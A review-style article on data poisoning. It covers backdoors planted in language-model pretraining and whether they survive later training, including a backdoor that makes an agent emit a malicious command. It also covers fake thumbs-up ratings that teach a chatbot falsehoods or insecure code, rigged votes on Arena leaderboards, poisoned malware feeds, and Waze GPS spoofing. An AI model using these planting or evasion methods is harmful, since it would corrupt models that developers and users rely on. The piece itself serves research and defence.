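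In these experiments, one can't predict the result from the count or percentage of poisoned examples without also knowing what the clean data looks like. This may help explain why clean data did so little to stop the fine-tuning attacks in the 2025 paper. For Llama, Souly and colleagues paired every harmful answer that followed a trigger with a refusal to a request without one, and Clarke and colleagues found that this kind of contrast helps an attacker. Nobody has shown the effect in pretraining, where most of the clean text looks nothing like the poison. In fine-tuning, however, it means that a developer who tests a suspicious batch of examples by training on that batch alone could wrongly clear it.

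### What survives later training

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to test whether the effects of poisoned pretraining data survive when a model is later trained on clean data to be an assistant. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. Each model's poisoned documents were one of four kinds of imitation chat. They then trained the models on clean data with supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation.

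| Planted behaviour | Trigger | After clean training |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Up to 100% of prompts |
| Repeating the prompt, which may be confidential | Yes | Leaked more than a hand-written attack on clean models, above 1 billion parameters |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable loss of safety |
| Preferring one product, or a false fact, over another | No | Consistent bias remained |

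Zhang and colleagues also tested the gibberish attack at lower rates. It clearly persisted when planted text made up 0.001% of their dataset (1 million tokens), but not at 0.0001% (100,000 tokens). In the 2025 experiment, the threshold lay between 168,000 tokens (100 documents) and 420,000 tokens (250 documents). The two results are consistent, but Zhang and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of text, so they could not tell whether the number of planted tokens or their share of the dataset mattered.

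Their argument that an attacker could realistically poison 0.1% of the training data is weaker. They multiply the 6.5% of Wikipedia that Carlini and colleagues considered open to poisoning by Wikipedia's 4.3% share of the original Olmo training data, which gives about 0.27%. But the 6.5% is the chance that one well-timed edit would succeed, not the share of Wikipedia that one attacker could control.

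Souly and colleagues (2025) also found some evidence that backdoors may not persist. They took models with a backdoor that made them switch to German and fine-tuned them on German questions with English answers. About 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30% in GPT-3.5-turbo, and 2,000 cut it almost to zero in Pythia. Ordinary pretraining on clean text also weakened the backdoor, but slowly.

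These German examples directly taught the opposite of the planted behaviour, and a developer would need to know what an attacker had planted to write them on purpose. Safety training may do something similar by accident, since it teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. That would explain why the harmful-request backdoor disappeared in the 2024 experiment while the gibberish one survived. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may instead have been too weak to learn to answer harmful requests coherently.

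The command-running agents that Hu and colleagues built in 2026 are the strongest evidence so far that a pretraining backdoor can survive later training. With the file-path trigger and 32 attempts at each prompt, the attack's success rate against their largest model was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning and hardly changed during preference training and reinforcement learning. Success depended mostly on how the poison was written. Imitation chats like those from 2024 had a success rate of only 3.2%, while the successful documents stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a routine software fix. The researchers think clean conversations overwrite a habit of response more easily than something the model has learned as a fact.

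Much smaller amounts of poison barely worked. Hu and colleagues planted 2,500 documents in 100 billion tokens, using a string of rare characters as the trigger, and the finished agent produced the malicious command on 1.4% of prompts. The documents were 0.0005% of the data, or about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish in the 2025 experiment. Twenty times as much poison gave a rate of 0.8%, so these single runs are noisy. Still, planting a specific action that survives all later training seems to take far more text than planting gibberish. Hu and colleagues trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, so it is unknown whether the amount needed stays constant as datasets grow.

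Larger models were more vulnerable in this experiment. At 0.1% poison with the file-path trigger, the attack's success rate rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. This trend does not hold for every kind of poison, since Graf and colleagues found that larger models kept less of a planted brand preference after fine-tuning.

### False medical claims

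A model that gives bad medical advice does harm without any trigger. In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* paper, Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001% of a training dataset with medical misinformation. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, harmful completions rose by 4.8% while scores on standard benchmarks stayed the same, so a developer who relied on those benchmarks would not have noticed the change.

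Alber and colleagues also built a filter that checks a model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established links between medical concepts. The filter caught 91.9% of the harmful answers and had an F1 score of 85.7%. F1 combines the share of harmful answers caught with the share of alarms that are correct, so these figures imply that about one alarm in five was false.

The 4.8% increase is small next to the near-total success of the gibberish attack, but every user who asks about the topic is exposed to it. The experiment does not show that a fixed number of false articles would have the same effect on a larger model. Unlike a nonsense trigger phrase, false statements about vaccines or drugs compete directly with true ones, and a larger dataset will normally contain more of both.

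### Poison Fountain

In January 2026, a group of AI industry workers launched Poison Fountain, a campaign to make models worse by feeding bad data to the programs that collect web pages for training. Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026) explains that the campaign asks website owners to link to pages prepared with incorrect or harmful content. Because the owners cooperate, the campaign does not have to get past moderators or spam filters.

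The 250-document result inspired the project, according to a report in The Register quoted in Briefly's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them*. The report says the research showed that a few malicious documents can "degrade model quality". But the poisoned models in the experiment wrote gibberish only after the trigger, so a user who never typed it would not have noticed anything.

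General damage seems to depend on the share of poison instead. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of models that differed only in whether part of their data was corrupted, and compared their perplexity on clean text. The relative increase Δ followed an approximate power law in the poisoning rate ε:

Δ ≈ *C*ε*ᵃ*

Surprisingly, the exponent *a* was not a whole number. In a well-behaved model, a small share ε of poisoned data shifts the parameters by an amount proportional to ε. Because the loss is flat at its minimum, it rises in proportion to the square of that shift, so *a* should be 2.

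Halder and colleagues attribute the difference to rare examples that carry a lot of information. Limiting the influence of extreme examples loses some of that information, but giving them full weight also lets the poison affect the learner. In a simplified, exactly solvable model, the best balance gives an exponent of 2 − 2/*q* when data is plentiful relative to the number of dimensions and *q*/(*q* + 2) otherwise, where a larger *q* means that extreme examples are rarer. For *q* = 4, the exponents are 1.5 and about 0.67.

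If the exponent *a* is positive, a fixed number of planted documents does less general damage as the dataset grows. For *a* = 0.67, ten times as much clean data would cut the damage to about a fifth. This estimate is rough because *C* and *a* both changed with model size and training length, and the experiments used higher poisoning rates than most backdoor research.

Poison Fountain would therefore need to supply a meaningful share of a dataset to make a model noticeably worse overall. In Olmo 3's main mix, 0.1% is 5.9 billion tokens, all of which would have to survive filtering. Even that might not be enough, since models Hu and colleagues poisoned at 0.1% did as well as clean ones on general benchmarks. The comparison is imperfect because they wrote their poison to plant a backdoor, not to spread errors. The campaign could more plausibly do harm on obscure subjects, where a few hundred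 wrong pages might outnumber the correct ones.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, a collection of pro-Russian sites, is the largest known attempt to influence chatbots through web content. VIGINUM, a French government agency, exposed it in February 2024 under the name Portal Kombat and counted more than 190 sites in many languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a report on a multilingual language model, cites research finding that the network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. The articles seem intended for few human readers. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, calls the tactic "LLM grooming".

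Much of this material is now available for training. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by a research group at the Atlantic Council, found only 37 articles from the network in Common Crawl in November 2024. A year later there were about 40,000 from the English-language site, which publishes a sitemap that makes its pages easy for crawlers to find. Each crawl holds about 2 billion pages, so 40,000 articles would be 0.002% of a single crawl, and these are spread over several.

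The 250-document experiment, which DFRLab cites as a reason for concern, does not justify concern about the Pravda articles. All 250 documents taught one fixed response to one phrase, whereas the Pravda articles make many different claims that compete with other reporting. The experiment also does not support DFRLab's argument that only a full retraining can remove harmful content once a model has learned it. Later training removed some backdoors and weakened others. But concern about less widely used languages seems justified, because a few thousand articles can be a much larger part of the training data on a subject in those languages.

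To avoid this risk, TildeOpen's developers removed domains under EU sanctions, counting the Pravda network among them, and filtered other Russian-language pages by topic.

### Trained in or looked up

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, audited ten leading chatbots and found that they repeated false claims from the Pravda network in about a third of responses. That rate applies to the auditors' own questions, not to everyday use. The audit also does not show whether the chatbots learned the claims in training or found them through retrieval, which means searching the web when a user asks a question and basing the answer on the results.

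Those who suspect training can point to text that models have memorised. In January 2023, the Russian state outlet RT published an article about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, and Common Crawl archived it at least 17 times that year. DFRLab gave the article's opening sentence to Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model with no later training as an assistant. The model continued the text almost word for word, so propaganda can get through a large developer's filters and into a model.

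The researchers supplied the article's own opening, so this does not show that the model would repeat the claim when someone asks about Ukraine. The test also cannot settle the question for Pravda, because the model's training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles. A failed completion is also hard to interpret. DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce another Russian site with nearly 10,000 archived pages and took this as a sign that archived pages do not always reach training, but a model can also be trained on a page once without memorising it.

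Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a technology journalist who invented a hot-dog-eating championship on his personal website and ranked himself first among technology reporters. Leading chatbots were repeating the claim in less than 24 hours. Nobody trains and releases a large model that quickly, so despite the post's title, the chatbots almost certainly got the claim by searching the web, not from their training data. Nothing else on the web contradicted the page, and Pravda articles may have the same advantage on minor stories that reliable outlets ignore.

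The dates also make retrieval a better explanation than training for NewsGuard's 2025 result. Common Crawl held only a few dozen of the network's pages in late 2024, which can hardly account for a third of the answers from ten chatbots. Training could still have contributed if developers' own crawlers had collected far more of the network, or if other sites had copied its claims.

Auditors could separate the two explanations by asking the same questions with search on, with search on but the Pravda sites blocked, and with search off. If the false claims disappear once the sites are blocked, the chatbots were looking them up, and the provider can fix the problem by keeping the block. Claims that persist with search off must come from training, though possibly from another site that made them first. Auditors could also ask about events after a model's training data ends, since the model can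 only have read about those through search.

To show that the network's own articles change a model's answers, a developer would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with the articles and one without, and compare their answers with search turned off. The effect could be so small that detecting it would take many questions and several training runs. TildeOpen's developers can already remove the articles, so they would mainly need to train a matching model on data that includes them.

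## False data from social media, users and sensors

Spam filters, traffic maps, chatbots and malware detectors all draw on data from the people and machines that use them. This data arrives continuously from accounts or devices that anyone may control, and service operators keep updating their systems with it. False ratings and GPS readings go straight to the service that requested the data, whereas text planted on the web reaches a training set only if a crawler finds it and a filter keeps it.

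False data can mislead a running system, enter a training set, or both. A traffic map showing a nonexistent jam corrects itself soon after the false reports stop, but a travel-time model trained on stored speeds from that road can keep the error until somebody removes the records and retrains it. Researchers have mostly studied the effects on running maps and leaderboards, whereas in experiments on chatbot ratings and malware feeds they have trained models on the false data.

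### Why one vote per account fails

Services that combine many reports often count one vote per account, which assumes that each account belongs to a different person. A Sybil attack, in which one party runs many accounts, breaks this assumption. If *h* honest accounts report on something, an attacker can outvote them with *h* + 1 accounts, which cost (*h* + 1)*c* at a price of *c* each. The vote therefore offers almost no protection when accounts are nearly free. Even on a popular service, *h* is often small, since an app with 50 million users may have only two on a particular road at three in the morning.

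Accounts can be very easy to create in bulk. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2015) found in *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services* that one simple script could register 1,000 accounts a day with Waze, Google's navigation app. The latest version of the app at the time verified new accounts by text message, but an attacker could use an older version that lacked this check, or a disposable phone number.

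Many services limit how much each account can do. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), by researchers at Google and four universities, gives a cost formula that shows what such a limit achieves. Leaving out the one-off cost of preparing the attack, it is

cost = ⌈*N*/*m*⌉ × *c*(account) + *N* × *c*(action)

where *N* is the number of actions the attacker needs, *m* is the number allowed per account, and the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose an attacker needs 10,000 false reports and accounts cost 50 cents. With a limit of 100 reports per account, the accounts cost $50. Cutting the limit to 10 raises the bill to $500, but it also blocks any honest user who has more than 10 things to report. Limits also create demand for more accounts. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, an overview by the then head of anti-abuse research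 at Google, describes busy black markets in accounts and IP addresses and names rate limiting as a major reason for them.

### Tay and the Gmail spam filter

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the best-known case of users corrupting a system that learned from them. Microsoft released it on Twitter and two messaging apps in March 2016, and in less than a day it was praising Hitler and abusing feminists, as CNN (2016) reported. Microsoft suspended the Twitter account within 16 hours, after more than 96,000 tweets, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*.

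But users had also discovered that Tay would post anything they wrote after the words "repeat after me". This required no learning, and some of Tay's worst posts may have been produced this way, so Tay is weaker evidence of data poisoning than its fame suggests.

Attempts to poison Gmail's spam filter are better evidence of what attackers want, because the only purpose of a false "not spam" report is to change how the filter treats later messages. Bursztein writes that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly report huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein does not say how much any of them changed the filter's decisions, so they show that real attackers target retraining, but not that they succeed.

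Bursztein recommends capping the number of examples each user or IP address can contribute, or giving each further report from the same user less weight. If each report counts half as much as the one before, a user who sends 1,000 reports has less than twice the influence of a user who sends one. This weighting doesn't reduce the influence of a spammer who sends one report from each of 1,000 accounts.

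His other two recommendations work no matter how many accounts the attacker has. Before releasing a retrained filter, the operator runs it on the same traffic as the old one and counts how many decisions change. The operator also keeps a "golden dataset", a curated set of known attacks and normal messages that every new version must classify correctly. A patient attacker might still shift the filter slightly at each update, so that no single comparison raises alarm. Also comparing each new version with one from a year ago would make that harder.

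### Thumbs up and thumbs down

Chatbot providers collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ordinary users and periodically train on them. This looks fairly safe because users can only rate answers, not write them.

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) got around that restriction by asking the model to pick at random between a true statement and a false one, then upvoting the false one when it appeared. The randomness matters because users can reward only answers that the model gives, and rewarding an answer it always gives teaches it little. Two open models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Zephyr-7B, produced the false statement 47% and 68% of the time, respectively.

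The researchers simulated one user's ratings instead of attacking a live chatbot. They mixed these ratings with ordinary preference data and trained Zephyr-7B on the result. In the main tests, 200 of the 2,000 rated answers were poisoned. The researchers then asked the model open questions and questions with two possible answers, one of them false.

| Planted content | False answer chosen from two | False content in open answers |
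|---|---|---|
| Facts about an invented animal, the "wag" | 51–65% | Model answered as before |
| False financial news | 80.7% | Model answered as before |
| Code that skips a security check | 53% | 60% |

Before the attack, the model chose the false statement about the wag 5% of the time. Random guessing between two answers would be wrong half the time, so the 51% rate after the attack suggests that the model had stopped favoring the true statement but had not learned the false one. The rate reached 65% when the attacker's prompt included the target question. In answers to open questions, even 2,000 poisoned ratings out of 5,000 had no effect on invented facts or news, and 5,000 out of 10,000 produced false answers only 16% of the time.

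The result for insecure code is more worrying. The model already knew how to write code that skips checking whether it is really connected to the website it requested. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to make it accept a new fact.

As in the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share. With 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time, up from 34% before the attack. The training method also made a large difference. These results come from KTO, which learns from individual ratings. With direct preference optimisation, Hillel and colleagues reported an effect of 11% on two-option questions about the wag and 5% on open ones. This is much smaller than the KTO result, although they call the two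 comparable.

A cap on ratings per account would stop one user from supplying 200, so the attacker would need many accounts. A provider could also discard ratings from conversations in which the prompt dictates the possible answers, since a thumbs-up there doesn't measure how well the model answers on its own. An attacker could probably disguise such prompts, but would still have to get the false statement to the model somehow.

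### Votes on public leaderboards

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks language models by popular vote. A user enters a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The site then fits a score *Q* to each model so that the scores explain the votes as well as possible:

P(model *i* beats model *j*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*Qᵢ* − *Qⱼ*)/*s*))

The constant *s* sets the scale. False votes distort a running ranking, and they enter a training set only if a developer trains on the published votes. All the attacks below were simulations built from past votes, so they did not change the real ranking.

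To promote one model on a voting-based leaderboard, an attacker first has to recognise its answers. The site discards votes on answers that mention a model's name, but *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* reports that a simple program that counts words can identify most models with over 95% accuracy if the attacker chooses the prompts well. In a simulation where the attacker voted only when the chosen model appeared, moving a model from fifth place to first took 3,127 votes. Getting those votes required about 206,000 prompts because the site picks the models at random. Near the bottom of the table, where models have fewer votes, climbing from 129th to 125th took 381 votes and 24,000 prompts.

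The researchers estimated that the attack would cost about $440 if the site had no defences, nearly all of it for building the detector. They suggested that the site ignore or give less weight to prompts that someone has used before. An attacker would then have to train a new detector for every prompt, at about $2.20 each, raising the cost of moving from fifth to first to roughly $450,000.

That estimate assumes that a detector works for only one prompt. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, trained one classifier to recognise 25 models and tested it on prompts that were not in its training data. On the real site, it correctly identified 22 to 30 of 30 answers from each of three models. Reusing one classifier costs far less than training thousands, so this defence is probably much weaker than the estimate implies. *InterPol* (2026)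 trains a detector for a chosen model without relying on hand-picked features such as word counts.

Min and colleagues also found that an attacker can raise a chosen model's rank by voting on other models. The site calculates all the scores together, so if a rival just above the chosen model loses to a third model, the rival's score falls and the chosen model may overtake it. They tested this by adding 20,000 votes to a history of about 1.7 million. The chosen model rose by about 4 places on average when the attacker voted only in matchups that included it, and by about 10 when the attacker voted in every matchup. It rose 5 or 6 places even when it never appeared in the new votes. These tests assumed that the attacker knew which models were answering. In a smaller simulation with 25 models, where the attacker relied on the classifier to identify them, the average gain was 3 to 5 places.

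*Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) finds the same indirect effect in a dataset of over 100,000 votes and proposes a much simpler rule. The attacker votes for the chosen model whenever it appears and otherwise votes for the worse answer. This rule requires no access to past votes.

To find users who keep voting for worse answers, the site can calculate how likely each user's votes would be if they came from an ordinary voter. This catches attackers who vote at random when the model they are promoting is absent, but attackers who copy the public ranking in those cases look normal. The site could publish a slightly scrambled ranking and look for voters whose choices match the errors, but more scrambling makes the ranking less useful to everyone else. Min and colleagues found that mixing in about 20% normal votes cut the detection rate for one of their strategies to 20%, while the attacker lost less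 than 15% of the gain. They also tried discarding any vote against a model with more than a 70% chance of winning, but the attack still gained at least 6 places. Such a filter also discards honest votes when the weaker model gives the better answer.

When two models are nearly tied, very few votes can decide which one ranks first. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) found that removing 0.003% of the votes could change the top-ranked model. That was two votes out of 57,477, and in both, the leading model had lost to a model ranked below 40th (The Decoder, *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*). Outsiders cannot delete votes, so this is a test of fragility, not an attack. MT-bench, which uses expert raters and 80 carefully written questions, was sturdier, and changing its top model required removing 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%.

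Chatbot Arena's operators said in January 2025 that they knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking. The site already had bot detection and rate limits, and it was adding logins.

### Shared malware feeds

Security companies retrain their malware detectors on files from public services such as VirusTotal, where anyone can upload a file for many antivirus programs to scan. *Being Single Has Benefits* (2020) describes an attack in which an outsider uploads many harmless files that share an unusual feature, and the antivirus programs correctly label them harmless. A detector trained on these files learns to treat the feature as a sign of safety, and then misses a particular piece of malware that has it. Uploading from a network of hijacked computers makes the files appear to come from many unrelated people, which is a Sybil attack.

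This is a clean-label attack. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (2020) traces the idea to early attacks on software that detected computer worms, which showed that an attacker could cause failures without controlling any labels.

*Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) goes further by making the antivirus programs assign the wrong label. The attack exploits differences between what antivirus software recognises and what a machine-learning detector recognises. The attacker alters files so that the antivirus software mislabels them, and training on these files makes the detector misclassify a chosen original. The researchers targeted 30 malicious programs, which they wanted detectors to miss, and 30 harmless ones, which they wanted detectors to block. Antivirus software and detectors trained on clean data had both classified all 60 correctly. The researchers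 trained eight types of detector on poisoned data and report that the attack was effective when the labels came from a single antivirus program, Microsoft Defender. They also tested labels combined from 13 programs.

This gives developers less reason to trust labels made by somebody else. It also lets an attacker harm a competitor by poisoning a detector so that it blocks the competitor's legitimate software. Developers could hold new files for a few weeks and scan them again before training, similar to the proposed delay for Wikipedia copies, but this would help only if the antivirus companies had corrected the error by then.

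### Simulated cars

Waze estimates traffic speed from the GPS readings of its users' phones. Wang and colleagues tested false readings on the live service, using empty roads in the middle of the night and stopping if a real user came near. They did not train a model on the readings.

The researchers first ran the Waze app on simulated phones, but a laptop could handle only ten at once. They then wrote small programs that each simulated a car by connecting directly to Waze's servers. One modest server could run 1,000 of them with 2% of its processing power. When the simulated cars drove slowly along a highway in rural Texas, a traffic jam appeared on the map within five minutes and stayed there for the full hour of the test. On a road with no real users, a single slow car could produce a jam.

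Waze reroutes drivers when another road looks faster, so false jams can send real drivers on a detour. A false jam disappeared 25 to 30 minutes after the cars stopped coming, or within about 5 minutes of traffic returning to normal speed. Google Maps also showed false accident reports, which it used without checking, but it did not show false jams.

Waze may well have changed since 2015, but the weakness Wang and colleagues describe is more general. A server that receives a position over the internet cannot directly verify that a phone is really there.

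### Combining readings from many sensors

In crowdsensing, many phones or instruments report the same quantity, and the operator combines their readings into one value. The method used to combine them determines how much a few false readings can change the result.

Suppose ten thermometers report the temperature in a square. Eight are honest and read 19.8, 19.9, 19.9, 20.0, 20.0, 20.1, 20.1 and 20.2 °C, with a mean of 20.0. An attacker controls the other two and reports 35 °C from both. The mean of all ten is then

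(160 + 35 + 35) / 10 = 23.0

False readings shift the mean by their share of the data times their distance from the true value. If the true temperature is 20 °C and 20% of the readings are false values of 35 °C, the mean rises by 0.2 × 15 = 3 degrees. The error has no upper limit, because it grows with the false value. If the false readings were 90 °C instead, the mean would rise to 34 °C.

The median is the middle value after sorting, or the average of the middle two if the number of readings is even. Here the middle two are 20.0 and 20.1, so the median is 20.05 whether the attacker reports 35 or 90. A trimmed mean drops a fixed number of readings from each end and averages the rest. Dropping two from each end leaves 19.9, 20.0, 20.0, 20.1, 20.1 and 20.2, which also average 20.05. Dropping one from each end leaves in one of the false readings and gives 21.9.

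As long as fewer than half the readings are false, the median stays between the lowest and highest honest readings. A trimmed mean also stays in this range if the operator drops at least as many readings from each end as there are false ones. This guarantee is less useful when honest readings vary widely. If some thermometers are in the sun and others in the shade, an attacker can push the median several degrees towards one group.

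An attacker can also adapt to the method used to combine reports. The 2022 survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* describes DeepPois, an attack on TruthFinder, a system that estimates the most likely value from conflicting reports and gives more weight to sources it rates as reliable. The attack used only the false sources' own readings and the published results, and learned by trial and error how to distort the results without being detected. DeepPois scored better than the two comparison methods, but the score was the reward it was trained to maximise, which is hard to convert into an error in degrees. The experiment did not train another model on the distorted results.

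The median also protects only the combined value. If the developer stores all ten raw readings and later trains a forecasting model or a factory fault detector on them, the two false readings are still in the training set. Removing every extreme reading first would exclude them, but it would also exclude the reading from the thermometer that really was next to a fire, and a model meant to warn of fires needs that example.

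### When false sources are the local majority

Now suppose the attacker controls six of the ten thermometers and reports 35 °C from each, while the other four read 19.8, 20.0, 20.0 and 20.2.

| Method | Two of ten false | Six of ten false |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 23.0 °C | 29.0 °C |
| Trimmed mean, one dropped from each end | 21.9 °C | 29.4 °C |
| Trimmed mean, two dropped from each end | 20.05 °C | 30.0 °C |
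| Median | 20.05 °C | 35.0 °C |

The median now equals the value the attacker chose, and the plain mean does best. The honest thermometers are now the minority, so a method that discards minority readings discards theirs.

The attacker doesn't need a majority of all the sensors to do this. If a city has 10,000 honest thermometers and four of them are in this square, adding six false ones there gives the attacker 0.06% of the city's data but 60% of the square's. A low overall poisoning rate can therefore hide a high rate in one place, and a model trained on the city's data will learn about that square mostly from the attacker.

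Waze had a similar weakness. Wang and colleagues sent groups of slow and fast simulated cars down the same road and worked out how the service combined their speeds. It took a weighted average that favoured the larger group:

speed = (*S*(larger group) × *N*(larger group) + *S*(average) × *N*(smaller group)) / *N*(all cars)

Here *S* is a speed and *N* a number of cars. The formula favours whichever group has more cars. If three real cars travel at 65 mph and two false ones at 10 mph, the plain average is 43 mph but the formula gives about 56 mph, which gives the real drivers some protection. With three false cars and two real ones, the formula helps the attacker by giving about 19 mph instead of the plain average of 32 mph. The highways the researchers tested showed a jam below 40 mph.

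No averaging method can fix this, because the readings alone do not show which group is real. The operator needs other evidence, such as a thermometer it owns or readings from the next street. Wang and colleagues proposed checking whether phones had been near each other. The server instructs one phone to broadcast a random Wi-Fi network name and another nearby phone to report the name it detects. In tests on a highway at about 65 mph, this worked 98% of the time when the cars were less than 80 metres apart and less than 10% of the time beyond 140 metres.

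Each successful meeting adds a link between two accounts. Simulated cars can claim to have met one another, but they can link to real traffic only through phones that the attacker owns and drives around. A thousand false cars behind one real phone would form a cluster with very few connections to other accounts, and the operator could exclude their readings from both the live map and any later training set. The researchers tested this detection method in simulations. It is likely to work best in cities, where honest drivers meet often. Honest drivers also have few links on empty rural roads, where a single false car can create a jam.

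## Careless and malicious labellers

Labellers are paid, so each has an account and a payment record that should help a developer trace the source of the labels. But the person doing the work may not be the one named on the account, or may have handed the work to a chatbot. Reporters have documented plenty of misconduct by labellers who wanted money. A labeller who wanted to change a model could exploit the same weaknesses, and researchers showed in 2023 that an attacker can plant a backdoor by changing only the labels.

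### How outsourced labelling works

Some developers post small tasks on an open marketplace such as Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), where any registered worker can take them. Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) note in *Label Poisoning is All You Need* that MTurk workers labelled the more than 14 million images in ImageNet, a popular dataset for training image classifiers. Other developers hire a labelling company. Scale AI, one of the best known, recruits workers through its own platforms, Remotasks and Outlier.

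The customer or the labelling company first designs the task, including the instructions and the list of permitted answers. Workers cannot choose an answer that is not on the list.

*Scams and Shadow Workers*, an investigation by the European non-profit AlgorithmWatch, describes a largely automated recruitment process at companies like Outlier. Applicants enter a name, address and phone number, confirm the number, and submit identity and tax documents. After that, anyone who can log in to the account can label data. Outlier pays according to local wages, so the same work earns far more on a European account than on an Indian one.

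Subcontracting brings in people the developer may never hear of. A developer can hire Scale, which engages a contractor through Outlier. The contractor may then let somebody else use the account for a share of the pay. Scale and the contractor can each change who does the work without telling the developer.

The platform also decides which worker gets which item. A worker normally labels whatever item the platform sends next, but someone who controls the allocation can send every picture of a truck to the same few accounts.

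Payment per task rewards speed. If a platform pays 10 cents a label, a worker who spends a minute on each earns $6 an hour, while one who clicks at random every ten seconds earns $36. Random clicking would earn less than honest work only if reviewers rejected more than five in six of the random answers. If the task has only two answers, about half the random clicks are right by luck, so rejecting wrong answers is not enough. The platform has to ban the account, which deters a spammer only if a new account is hard to get.

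Reviewers who approve or correct other people's work can change far more labels than an ordinary worker can, and whoever combines the answers and delivers the final file can change all of them.

### Four reasons for a wrong label

If a dataset labels a picture of a truck "deer", the file does not show why. The reason matters because it affects where the other wrong labels are.

| Kind of bad label | What the labeller wants | Where the wrong labels fall |
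|---|---|---|
| Honest error | To do the job | On difficult items or where the instructions are unclear |
| Low-effort spam | To get paid faster | Anywhere, whatever the item shows |
| Undisclosed use of AI tools | To save time or effort | On items the tool gets wrong |
| Deliberate manipulation | To change the model | On items the attacker chooses |

Honest errors and spam do the least damage when several people label each item, because different people rarely make the same mistake. Undisclosed AI use removes some of that protection. If two of three labellers copy answers from the same chatbot, and it is wrong 10% of the time, their majority vote is also wrong 10% of the time, compared with 2.8% for three independent labellers with the same error rate. The effect on the label is the same as if one person ran both accounts, even though nobody intended it.

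A malicious labeller can imitate one who makes honest mistakes or one who is careless. A dog deliberately labelled "cat" looks like an honest error, and a batch with a few random mistakes looks like the work of someone in a hurry.

### How many crowd workers use AI

The best-known estimate, from a 2023 study by Veselovsky and colleagues, is that 33–46% of MTurk workers used a language model when asked to summarise text. Chatbots have since become better and more familiar.

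In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin (*A Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026) gave the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy to 50 people on Prolific, a platform used mainly by academic researchers, and 49 on MTurk. The survey page recorded keystrokes, copying and pasting. The researchers flagged participants who both copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere, pasted at least once per open question, or admitted using AI. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on MTurk.

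These percentages represent four people on Prolific and 41 on MTurk. With samples this small, the true rate on Prolific could plausibly be from 3% to 19%, but the gap between the platforms is far too large to be due to chance. All participants were in the United States and had an approval rate above 98% for earlier work, so a good record offered little protection on MTurk.

The MTurk figure does not show that five in six workers there use AI, because Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used it, and some of those who admitted it may have been clicking at random. About 41% of the MTurk participants also connected from closely related internet addresses, compared with none on Prolific. If a few people were running many accounts, the study counted each of them repeatedly.

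A survey also differs from labelling. Only 67.4% of suspected AI users answered a multiple-choice reading check correctly, compared with 90.9% of other participants, even though current chatbots can easily answer the question. The researchers suspect that the AI users relied on AI for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the rest. The results therefore apply more to jobs in which labellers write explanations or model answers than to jobs in which they choose a label such as "truck" from a list.

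Stopping people from using AI does not necessarily produce better data. When the researchers disabled copying and pasting for another 51 MTurk participants, at least 27.5% still appeared to use AI, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question. On Prolific, the researchers detected no AI use among participants they had asked not to use it, but this could be luck because the comparison group had only four cases.

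The detection method depends on people copying and pasting, so it would miss an AI agent that fills in the form by itself. Xu and Malkin found no agents among their participants, but they collected the data before such tools were generally available. When they later tried several agents on the survey, some identified themselves as AI and refused to answer.

### Spam in Scale AI's work for Google

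The most detailed public account of spam at a labelling company concerns Scale AI's work for Google. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises a 2025 investigation by *Inc.* magazine, which obtained internal Scale documents about "Bulba Experts", a programme in which specialists were supposed to help train Google's AI. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded the programme with gibberish, false information and reasoning written by ChatGPT.

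Former contractors told the magazine that many spammers still got paid, and that some returned after a ban by hiding their location. A former manager who reviewed work at Remotasks said that nobody checked whether contributors had the degrees a project required. The manager also said that the team that allocated workers once sent 800 spammers to the manager's team, where they spammed every task.

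Scale disputed the story and said it had safeguards to remove spam before delivering anything to customers. The internal documents are good evidence that the company had a spam problem, but former contractors' memories are weaker evidence of its size. Neither shows how much spam reached Google or whether it changed a model.

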